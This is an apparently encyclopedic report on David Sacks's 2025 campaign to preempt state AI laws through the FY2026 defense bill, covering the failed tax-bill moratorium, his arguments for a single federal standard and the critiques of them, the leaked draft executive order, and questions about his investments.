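# David Sacks's push for federal preemption of state AI laws in the 2026 US defense bill

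## State AI laws and the first attempt to block them, to July 2025

In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, led an attempt to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws. He and his allies in Congress hoped to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Republican leaders abandoned the attempt on December 2, and nine days later President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected a similar measure on July 1, when it voted 99–1 to remove it from a tax and spending bill.

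### What the states had passed

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but state legislatures had been active. People in the debate often cited about 1,100 state bills and about 100 new laws in 2025. Both numbers are roughly right, but they come from different counts. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws by November 21, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives full-year totals of 1,208 bills and 144 laws, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves the legislatures, tracked 1,033 bills, according to a supplement to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). A conference official put the number of new laws at about 100, PYMNTS reported.

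Most of these measures put no duties on AI companies. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, and only 28 contained mandates for the private sector, most of them for a single industry or use. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), arguing against the deregulators, cited a stricter tracker that includes only bills applying generally to private organizations. In July that tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed, though this count doesn't measure how much those six require of companies. The federation also noted that state legislators had introduced nearly 250,000 bills in total in the previous legislative year, so a thousand AI bills would be about 0.4% of them.

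Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, was one of three measures that came up repeatedly. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, those that weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. It requires impact assessments and the disclosure of foreseeable risks, according to The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. Colorado's legislators later postponed its start to June 2026, and no state passed anything as broad in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*.

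California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of developer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required these developers to disclose safety plans and safety incidents, according to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, a survey by an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign a version of it until December, so only the Colorado act was law when the Senate voted in July.

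### Preemption, moratorium and federal standard

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law on the same subject, so that the state can no longer enforce it. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a guide for members of Congress, that a statute can preempt state law expressly or by implication, where courts infer preemption from the statute's structure and purpose. Congress can also add savings clauses, usually called carve-outs in the AI debate, to protect certain kinds of state law.

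A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classed the 2025 proposal as express preemption. That seems legally right, since the proposal would have explicitly told states what they could not enforce. But a moratorium need not replace state rules with federal ones. Alvarez (2025) uses this difference to distinguish the two terms in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In her usage, preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium only suspends the states' authority.

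A federal standard replaces the states' rules with one set of national rules, as Congress did for food labels in 1990. According to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation by the newsletter Obsolete, Congress had "never really" preempted state laws without putting a federal regulation in their place. That slightly overstates the case, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters of the moratorium liked to cite, barred states from taxing internet access without imposing a federal tax. But, as Alvarez replies, that law dealt with one well-defined activity, while "AI" includes hiring software, election deepfakes and much else.

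Congress could also preempt some state laws and leave others in place. Two recent federal privacy bills, neither of which passed, would have overridden certain state privacy statutes but kept others that protect consumers and civil rights. Alvarez prefers a federal floor modeled on the Clean Air Act, which lets states go further than the national minimum. A floor would protect people in states that have no AI law. It would do little for companies that object to the "patchwork", preemption supporters' word for AI laws that differ from state to state, because some states would still have stricter laws than others.

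People often confused these options. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described the moratorium as aiming at a uniform federal framework, but the proposal contained no framework. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a technology conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing." He then became one of the moratorium's main backers in the House.

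### The moratorium in the tax bill

That measure was a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of Trump's agenda. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) stresses that it would have barred such state laws entirely, rather than overriding only those that conflict with federal law. The House text did exempt criminal laws and laws that "facilitate" AI, though Alvarez thinks courts would have struggled to decide which laws counted as facilitating it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the ban would have reached more than 200 existing state laws. The House passed the bill in May, 215 to 214.

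Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the push for the provision in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. But the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have too little to do with the budget. A ban on state AI laws has no obvious budgetary purpose, so Cruz tied it to federal funding. He first proposed to exclude states that regulate AI from a $42 billion federal broadband program, as Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports, and then tied the ban to a new $500 million fund. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, allowed the provision on June 21, and Obsolete reported that some lobbyists and former Senate staff were astonished.

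She reopened the question a few days later because the draft did not make clear whether a state could lose its share of the older, much larger program. Under the revised text, a state would risk that only if it accepted some of the new money.

Tying the ban to broadband grants solved the procedural problem but increased political opposition. Poor and rural states, many of them Republican, depend most on such grants. Montana and New York were due similar sums, which equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the link to the grants backfired. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the provision. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, as did more than 140 civil society groups and the hard-right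 House Freedom Caucus. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called it "far too blunt an instrument."

By the last weekend of June, Cruz needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state's ELVIS Act bars people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. On June 29, the two senators announced a compromise, a five-year ban that would spare state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, voice and likeness. But even those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, in an analysis relayed by Obsolete, expected significant litigation over that phrase and doubted that the carve-outs would protect the laws they were meant for.

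Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night. She joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate took up the amendment after four in the morning on July 1. Cruz proposed a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The amendment passed 99–1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the larger bill, cast the only vote against it. Trump signed the larger bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

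Opponents have quoted the figure ever since, but it exaggerates their strength. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn was one, and News From The States expected three more, Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson, to vote against the moratorium. The true margin could therefore have been very thin. Cruz, who had an interest in saying so, said that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that an opponent, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier.

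Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, Republicans had nothing to gain by going on record for an unpopular moratorium that was going to fail. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's most vocal supporters, said that this was not a real vote and that senators were saving face, according to the blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Alvarez, who wanted the moratorium defeated, also warns against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to blocking state laws. She blames the defeat on bad drafting and the awkward workarounds that reconciliation required.

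The vote showed that a moratorium with no federal rules behind it could not unite the Republican majority, even when it needed only 51 votes and had White House support. It showed very little about support for a federal standard. Blackburn said in a statement, printed in full in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), that Congress could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. She did not object to preemption itself, but she wanted the federal protections first.

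### The defense bill and David Sacks

Any new attempt outside reconciliation would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. A standalone AI preemption bill was unlikely to get them. The alternative was to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year. The best known of these is the defense bill, which Congress had enacted for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The bill authorizes military programs and sets policy for them, but separate legislation provides the money.

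Members of Congress attach unrelated measures to the annual defense bill because it nearly always becomes law. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote with some unease that such additions had been rare only a few years earlier, but that now "entire bills are bolted on" (Thornberry 2021, *The National Defense Authorization Act*). One addition gave federal employees paid parental leave. House members filed 355 amendments for floor debate on the fiscal year 2016 bill and 752 on the fiscal year 2021 bill.

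The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a first draft of the defense bill, and each chamber amends and passes its own version. Negotiators then merge the two versions into a final text, which neither chamber can amend. A measure added at this stage gets no separate vote, so members who oppose it must either accept it or vote against the whole defense bill.

Custom sets some limits on adding unrelated measures to the defense bill. In the House committee, an amendment that touches another committee's subject needs a written waiver from that committee's chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). For unrelated measures in the final text, negotiators customarily seek the consent of the "four corners" (the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate committees responsible for the subject). No law requires this, and party leaders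 can ignore it, but they risk losing minority votes that the bill needs in the Senate. The main committees for AI are Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, so the four corners in 2025 were Republicans Cruz and Brett Guthrie and Democrats Cantwell and Frank Pallone. Cantwell had just co-sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium.

Sacks had been on the losing side of that vote. Trump had chosen him in December 2024 for a new post, usually called the White House AI and crypto czar. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies. He could keep his position there because he joined the White House as a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve at most 130 days in any 12 months and may continue private work. Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025)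 reported that on June 10, 2025, at an Amazon cloud-computing event, he called for removing regulatory red tape that held back AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that he had also praised the idea of a ban on state AI regulation, in public and in private, though Cruz was the measure's main public advocate in those months.

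## Sacks's case for one federal standard

In the autumn of 2025 Sacks began to argue for preemption openly and often. On *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors, he called the ban that the Senate had rejected "well-intentioned and well-motivated". He thought it had failed because Republicans did not want to look like allies of Big Tech, which he accused of censoring them during the pandemic. He believed the outcome helped Democratic states because they led in regulating AI. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said a "regulatory frenzy" in the states was encouraging "woke AI" and would hurt startups. On October 14 he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the frenzy, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

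Sacks gave his fullest statement on December 8, six days after Republican leaders abandoned the defense-bill attempt. In a long post on X headed "One Rulebook for AI", he tried to reassure Republicans who doubted the plan, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. He denied that he wanted an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium". According to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025), he wrote that the dispute was about "a question of jurisdiction". By that description, he was proposing to move AI regulation from the states to Washington, without yet saying how much regulation there would be.

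### Interstate commerce

Sacks argued that when a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks, "that is clearly interstate commerce". In a passage quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, he wrote that the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate such activity. His description of the industry is accurate, and his opponents mostly accept that Congress can therefore regulate it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agrees that Congress "undoubtedly" has the authority to preempt some state AI laws.

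But having that authority is not a reason to use it, and it doesn't determine how much Congress should preempt. Air travel crosses state lines as much as AI does. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, points out that when Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" in 1978, it left in place state laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and many other subjects (Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*).

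The commerce clause also does not by itself void state laws that Congress has left alone. Courts do strike down some of these laws under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine they inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. The doctrine mainly forbids protectionist laws, which help a state's own businesses by burdening competitors from elsewhere. Under a looser test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

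The Supreme Court took a narrow view of the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Because the state imports almost all its pork, most of the cost would fall on producers elsewhere. Two farm groups asked the Court for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. All nine justices refused, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). The Court observed that virtually all state laws have effects outside the state. The justices disagreed about how to apply *Pike*, so challenges under it remain possible but difficult.

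State AI laws are more like the pork law than like protectionist laws. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, no significant state AI law treats local and out-of-state companies differently. A challenger would therefore have to show that a law places an undue burden on interstate commerce. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, concedes in *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) that practical effects in other states are not enough to invalidate a law.

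Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make the best case for treating AI differently, in the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest another way, but they argue that an AI company can't afford to train a separate model for each state, and that a small change in training to satisfy one state could alter the model's answers everywhere. They compare this problem to Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which had disrupted a national road network and which the Supreme Court struck down in 1981.

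The comparison is persuasive for state laws that dictate how to train a model, but much weaker for laws that require a developer to publish a safety plan or a chatbot to display a warning, because those requirements don't change the model. Companies can also adapt some features to a user's location. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in.

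Frazier has since proposed a different test in the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026). The test is whether a state law undermines what the union needs to function, and he says the distinction matters because *Ross* narrowed the older doctrine. Opponents of state AI laws would have less use for a new doctrine if the existing one already voided those laws. Sacks expected the Justice Department to challenge the most burdensome state laws in court, partly on interstate-commerce grounds. But he said on December 16 that "we will ultimately need a law from Congress," according to Hugh Hewitt's radio transcript *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025).

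### The patchwork and startups

In the post, Sacks counted more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted laws. He warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states", a regime "worse than Europe". He had explained the comparison on *All-In*, saying the European Union had at least tried to give companies one authority to deal with, while American companies would have 50.

Sacks thought small companies would suffer most from differing state laws. "You have fifty different states running in fifty different directions," he told Bloomberg TV on December 12, the day after Trump signed the executive order, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Four days later he told Hewitt that companies would be filing reports with 50 regulators, under different definitions and deadlines. Big technology companies could afford that, he said, but startups would get "tangled up".

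The number of bills is poor evidence for this. Most bills never pass, and most of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 put no duties on private companies. Bullock expects the vast majority of new state laws to impose no meaningful burden on developers. The next month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks blurred the difference between bills and laws when he spoke of "1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

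His favorite example of a reporting burden, California's SB 53, is also a poor illustration of the burden on startups. It covers developers of the most advanced models, so a startup that builds a product on another company's model has nothing to file. Sacks said on *All-In* that the law wasn't bad by itself but that trouble would come when every state wrote its own. He later told Hewitt it was "burdensome in and of itself". New York did pass its own version, but Frazier and Thierer, who want Congress to take over the subject, describe the two bills as similar.

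Supporters outside the administration had better evidence, most of it from Colorado. Colorado's act covers companies that use high-risk systems as well as those that build them, so it applies to far more than a few large laboratories. The R Street Institute (2025) notes that states could not agree on what "high-risk" means or on who counts as a "developer" or a "deployer". It also quotes Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the act, warning of "a complex compliance regime" and asking Congress for a federal approach. And it cites a Common Sense Institute estimate that the act could lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs by 2030, though no company had yet had to comply with the act.

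Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues more generally that established companies with large legal departments can handle differing state laws while startups with little capital can't, so rules meant to restrain Big Tech may end up protecting it. This is plausible, but it supports state exemptions for small companies as well as federal preemption.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that the complaint "rings hollow", because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local regulation. The comparison helps the states less than it seems to, because Congress has set national rules for food labels, and federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. Those industries had a federal system to comply with, which AI companies lacked.

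### Ideology and California's influence

Sacks aimed his third argument at conservatives. He wrote that Colorado, California and Illinois had made AI developers liable for "algorithmic discrimination", which includes a "disparate impact" on protected groups. A decision system has a disparate impact if it produces worse results for one group, even unintentionally. Sacks thought developers could comply only by adding a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that would stop models from giving certain answers. "This type of ideological meddling is how we ended up with 'black George Washington,'" he wrote, referring to the historically inaccurate pictures that Google's Gemini had produced.

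State law had nothing to do with those pictures. Gemini produced them in February 2024, three months before Polis signed the Colorado act, which had still not taken effect when Sacks wrote. Even after it took effect, a bank testing its lending software for racial disparities would not change how a chatbot describes the Founding Fathers.

Sacks raised a stronger objection to the same act on Fox Business. Colorado would hold the developer responsible as well as the business that made the decision. He asked how developers could possibly foresee every use of their models, according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. A developer of a general-purpose model might respond by restricting it for everyone. That is a real drawback, but Congress could remove it by limiting developers' liability while leaving the rest of state AI law in place.

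Sacks argued that Republican states could not solve the problem themselves because California had "the most market power and nexus to AI development". He told Hewitt that nearly all the major AI companies are there, so its laws become the rules for the whole country. R Street shares this worry and calls it "the Sacramento effect". The worry has some basis, since when a company publishes a safety plan to comply with California law, everyone can read it.

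But to the extent that this argument is true, it weakens the warning about 50 different models. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they already have one rulebook, and the objection is to who wrote it. Conservatives could object to a federal rulebook for the same reason whenever Democrats controlled the government. MRC Free Speech America, which was sympathetic to Sacks, reported that some state officials feared a future Democratic administration could turn a single federal standard against them.

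### The "four Cs"

In much of the post, Sacks replied to conservatives who feared what states would lose. He listed four concerns, which he called the "four Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He added a fifth C, competitiveness, as the aim of the policy.

Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who had campaigned against the moratorium, used nearly the same list, with "conservatives" in place of "censorship". He was negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. But Davis wanted new federal safeguards on each subject in exchange for preemption, while Sacks mostly listed things that preemption would not change.

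His promise about communities was the safest of the four. He wrote that preemption would not force any town to accept a data center, and R Street likewise did not expect a federal framework to reach local permits. He answered concerns about creators by saying that copyright was already a federal matter, which is true but leaves out state laws that protect a person's voice or likeness, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had fought to save in June. He also argued that the federal government could protect speech from censorship better than the states could, though Texas and Florida had reason to doubt this because they had passed their own laws on online speech.

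Child safety was the most politically important of the four. Sacks wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable" state laws, so rules requiring online platforms to protect children would survive. His assurance depended on the meaning of "generally applicable", but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means. The only certain part is that such a law does not single out AI.

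Suppose a state requires companies offering AI chatbots to check users' ages and to keep the chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors. Although the law's whole purpose is child safety, it applies only to AI, so a court would probably find that it is not generally applicable, and the state could no longer enforce it. If the legislature imposed the same duties on every online service that minors use, the law would probably survive, even though it would regulate far more businesses.

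A legislature might also try something in between, regulating "any service that simulates a personal relationship" without mentioning AI. Bullock discusses the ELVIS Act as a law of this type because it covers voice copying by any technology, though legislators plainly passed it because of AI. He thinks four specialists might give four different answers about such laws, and that courts in different places would probably disagree too.

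Congress could avoid the problem by exempting child-safety laws whether or not they mention AI. The chatbot law would then stand as first written. Trump's executive order, signed three days after the post, leaves alone state AI laws related to children, according to *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025). Sacks was similarly broad with Hewitt, saying only that states had an interest in protecting child safety. Parents and governors who heard that assurance could easily have thought it covered a chatbot law, but under the wording of his post it probably did not.

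### Competition with China

Sacks wrote that a "confusing patchwork" would slow American companies and let China "race ahead". He told Hewitt that lost ground would be hard to recover because developers gather around the most widely used technology and tend to stay once they have built on it. R Street made the same argument about the worldwide spread of Chinese AI and used it to explain why preemption belonged in a defense bill.

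The administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which drew criticism. In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (2025), Lee called China a "useful bogeyman" that the White House forgot whenever technology companies wanted to sell there. Sacks defended the sales, telling Hewitt that the H200 was no longer a leading chip and that selling it would take revenue from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. This reasoning is open to dispute, but it is consistent with wanting to beat China.

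The larger problem with the China argument is that nobody had shown that state laws were delaying American AI. In the same interview, Sacks said that the United States was ahead, that companies were using all the AI chips they had bought, and that AI provided roughly half of economic growth. R Street expected AI companies to spend $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025. State laws were already in place, and Bullock found that those in force put no significant burden on developers. He acknowledges that early regulation of a new technology can be hard to undo, which is a reason to act before the damage appears. The China argument was therefore a prediction about what states would do next, and its strength depended on the evidence for that prediction.

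### What the standard would contain

DeSantis thought Congress could preempt state laws but objected that it "hasn't proposed any coherent regulatory scheme" and had just wanted to stop the states from acting for ten years, according to *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (Northey and Clark, 2025). Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, also saw little sign of agreement in Washington on what federal rules should be. Some critics accepted much of Sacks's diagnosis. Nabil (2025), in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, written for the National Taxpayers Union, agreed that the patchwork of state laws was becoming hard for developers to navigate, but complained that the administration was trying to block the states instead of building a federal framework.

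When Hewitt asked him about a new federal agency for AI, Sacks leaned toward leaving each use of AI to the agency already responsible for that field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for drug development. But he added that "we haven't made a final determination on that". By August 2026 he was deriding the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

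Other supporters of preemption were more specific. Frazier and Thierer proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, set national guidelines similar to those in California and New York for the most advanced models. R Street had suggested in November that the defense bill could pair a pause on state laws with federal measures on model safety and on chatbots used by children.

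Bullock's *AI Federalism*, published on November 24 during the defense-bill fight, describes how to design such a trade. He thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of advanced AI development, but he argues that Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates. If Congress passed whistleblower protections and transparency rules for the largest developers, it could override the matching parts of SB 53, but it would have no reason to override state laws on self-driving cars.

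Bullock also wants Congress to preempt only narrow kinds of law that it already understands. His main evidence is the history of electricity regulation. Cities and then states regulated electricity for decades before Congress took over interstate wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line sensibly in the 1880s, when power stations could serve only customers a few miles away. Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes decide that neither level of government should regulate something, but he thinks it should make that decision about a well-defined subject. He objects to banning state laws now on the promise of federal rules later, because the ban would remove much of the pressure on Congress to write those rules.

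Sacks's examples support a much narrower law than the one he wanted. On Bloomberg TV he called Colorado's act "probably the most excessive" state law and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California's or New York's. A federal statute covering only algorithmic discrimination and safety reporting would have met most of his specific complaints.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, had already proposed something close to that. His plan would set national transparency requirements for developers, slightly stricter than those the states had set, and in exchange preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is too broad but the balance is about right. Under Ball's plan, the preemption would lapse after three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal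 AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a later draft federal bill with the same term. Bullock suggests two years, noting that the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

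## The defense-bill attempt and its defeat, November and December 2025

While policy analysts were designing trades of this kind, House Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to a defense bill that was nearly finished. The House had passed its version on September 10 and the Senate on October 9, and neither addressed state AI laws. On Monday, November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told the congressional news outlet Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were looking for a way to block those laws and might use the defense bill. Negotiators expected to finish the final text that week, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

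Trump endorsed the plan on Truth Social the next evening. He wrote that state regulation was threatening the AI investment boom, repeated Sacks's complaint about "Woke AI", and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, when Cruz relayed his support. Duball wrote in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that open backing from the president might win over some earlier opponents.

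On November 19 a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked from the White House. The next day Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and Scalise were leading the drive in Congress, and that their main targets were regulations emerging in New York and California.

Support in Congress was already thin. Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said that day, "I think that's going to be out," according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he hadn't been focusing on the issue. Two sources told Reuters on November 21 that the White House had put the draft order on hold (*White House pauses executive order that would seek to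 preempt state laws*, 2025).

The argument continued over the Thanksgiving recess. On Tuesday, December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was still working with members of both chambers on a version that "preserves states' rights", but that "both sides are kind of dug in." Later that day Scalise gave up on the defense bill. He told reporters that it "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that Republicans were looking elsewhere, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

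The two Armed Services Committees released the agreed text on December 8, without the preemption provision. They had put that text into S. 1071, originally an unrelated bill. The House passed the bill on December 10 by 312 to 112 and the Senate on December 17 by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Trump signed it on December 18, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Neither chamber had voted on preemption.

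### What the provision would have done

Republican leaders never published a text for the measure. MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, complained in the first week that nobody outside the talks knew how many laws it would cover or how long it would last. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure, but news outlets did not know the details either. Two days after Scalise's retreat, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still found it unclear what the text would have been.

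Press accounts of its contents therefore differ. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, described a measure that would have stopped states from passing AI laws for a decade. The House moratorium in the spring was also for ten years, and the figure may have carried over from it. The Bloomberg and Axios reports, which relied on people close to the talks, gave no duration.

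The better-sourced reports differ on whether federal rules would have replaced state ones. Bloomberg reported that "some proposals" circulating in Congress contained a narrow set of federal standards. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, published on December 5, described a proposal to override most state AI laws with no new federal framework. Both can be true if several drafts were circulating, as Bloomberg's wording implies. Thune's remarks also suggest that the language was still changing. He said on November 19 that it should leave states "some role" while recognizing the importance of interstate commerce, and on the day the attempt collapsed he was still describing a search for something that would work.

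The evidence that leaders meant to pair preemption with child-safety rules is weaker. Trump wrote in his post that a federal standard could be set "in a way that protects children AND prevents censorship". He was promising a result, which does not establish that any draft contained such rules.

So Scalise, Cruz and the White House appear to have wanted to override many or most state AI laws, but had not settled what, if anything, Congress would put in their place. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had called the plan a "poison pill" on the day it became public. Later that week he said that a federal standard preempting the states "would be one thing", but that under this proposal states would have to do nothing until Congress worked out what it wanted.

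### The draft executive order

The leaked order showed much more clearly what the White House wanted. The six-page draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported on it first, and Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published the full text.

It would have given the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. One ground would have been that the laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to list the state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The Federal Communications Commission would have considered a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission would have explained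 when its ban on deceptive practices overrode state laws requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The draft order did not claim to repeal state laws, which an executive order can't do. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, thought the threat to federal money was the part most likely to influence legislatures. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would have lost access to the broadband grant money left over after paying for the networks, about $21 billion nationally. Federal agencies would also have examined whether they could deny those states other discretionary grants unless the states agreed not to enforce the laws. The draft revived the threat to broadband money that had turned Republican governors against the moratorium in June.

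Critics also noticed how often the draft mentioned Sacks's office. Nguyen wrote in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* that the order would have required every official carrying it out to consult Sacks and would have made him the gatekeeper of American AI policy. A technology adviser close to the White House told her that "power grab" was too strong but that the order was "definitely a consolidation" of his power. She also pointed out that the draft left out bodies with technical expertise, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

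She overstates it a little. Five of the draft's six operative sections name the special adviser for AI and crypto, but the section on funding does not. Most of the five only require consulting him, which would have left the formal decisions with the attorney general, the Commerce secretary and the heads of the two commissions. But Sacks would still have had a great deal of influence for an official limited to 130 days of work a year. He would have advised on which state laws the government listed, which it sued over and what disclosure standard might replace them, and drafted the legislative proposal for a national framework jointly with the White House's legislative affairs director.

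### Sacks's investments

As the talks over the defense bill were ending, the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments, according to TheWrap, and concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but public documents showed that he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in companies with some tie to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio.

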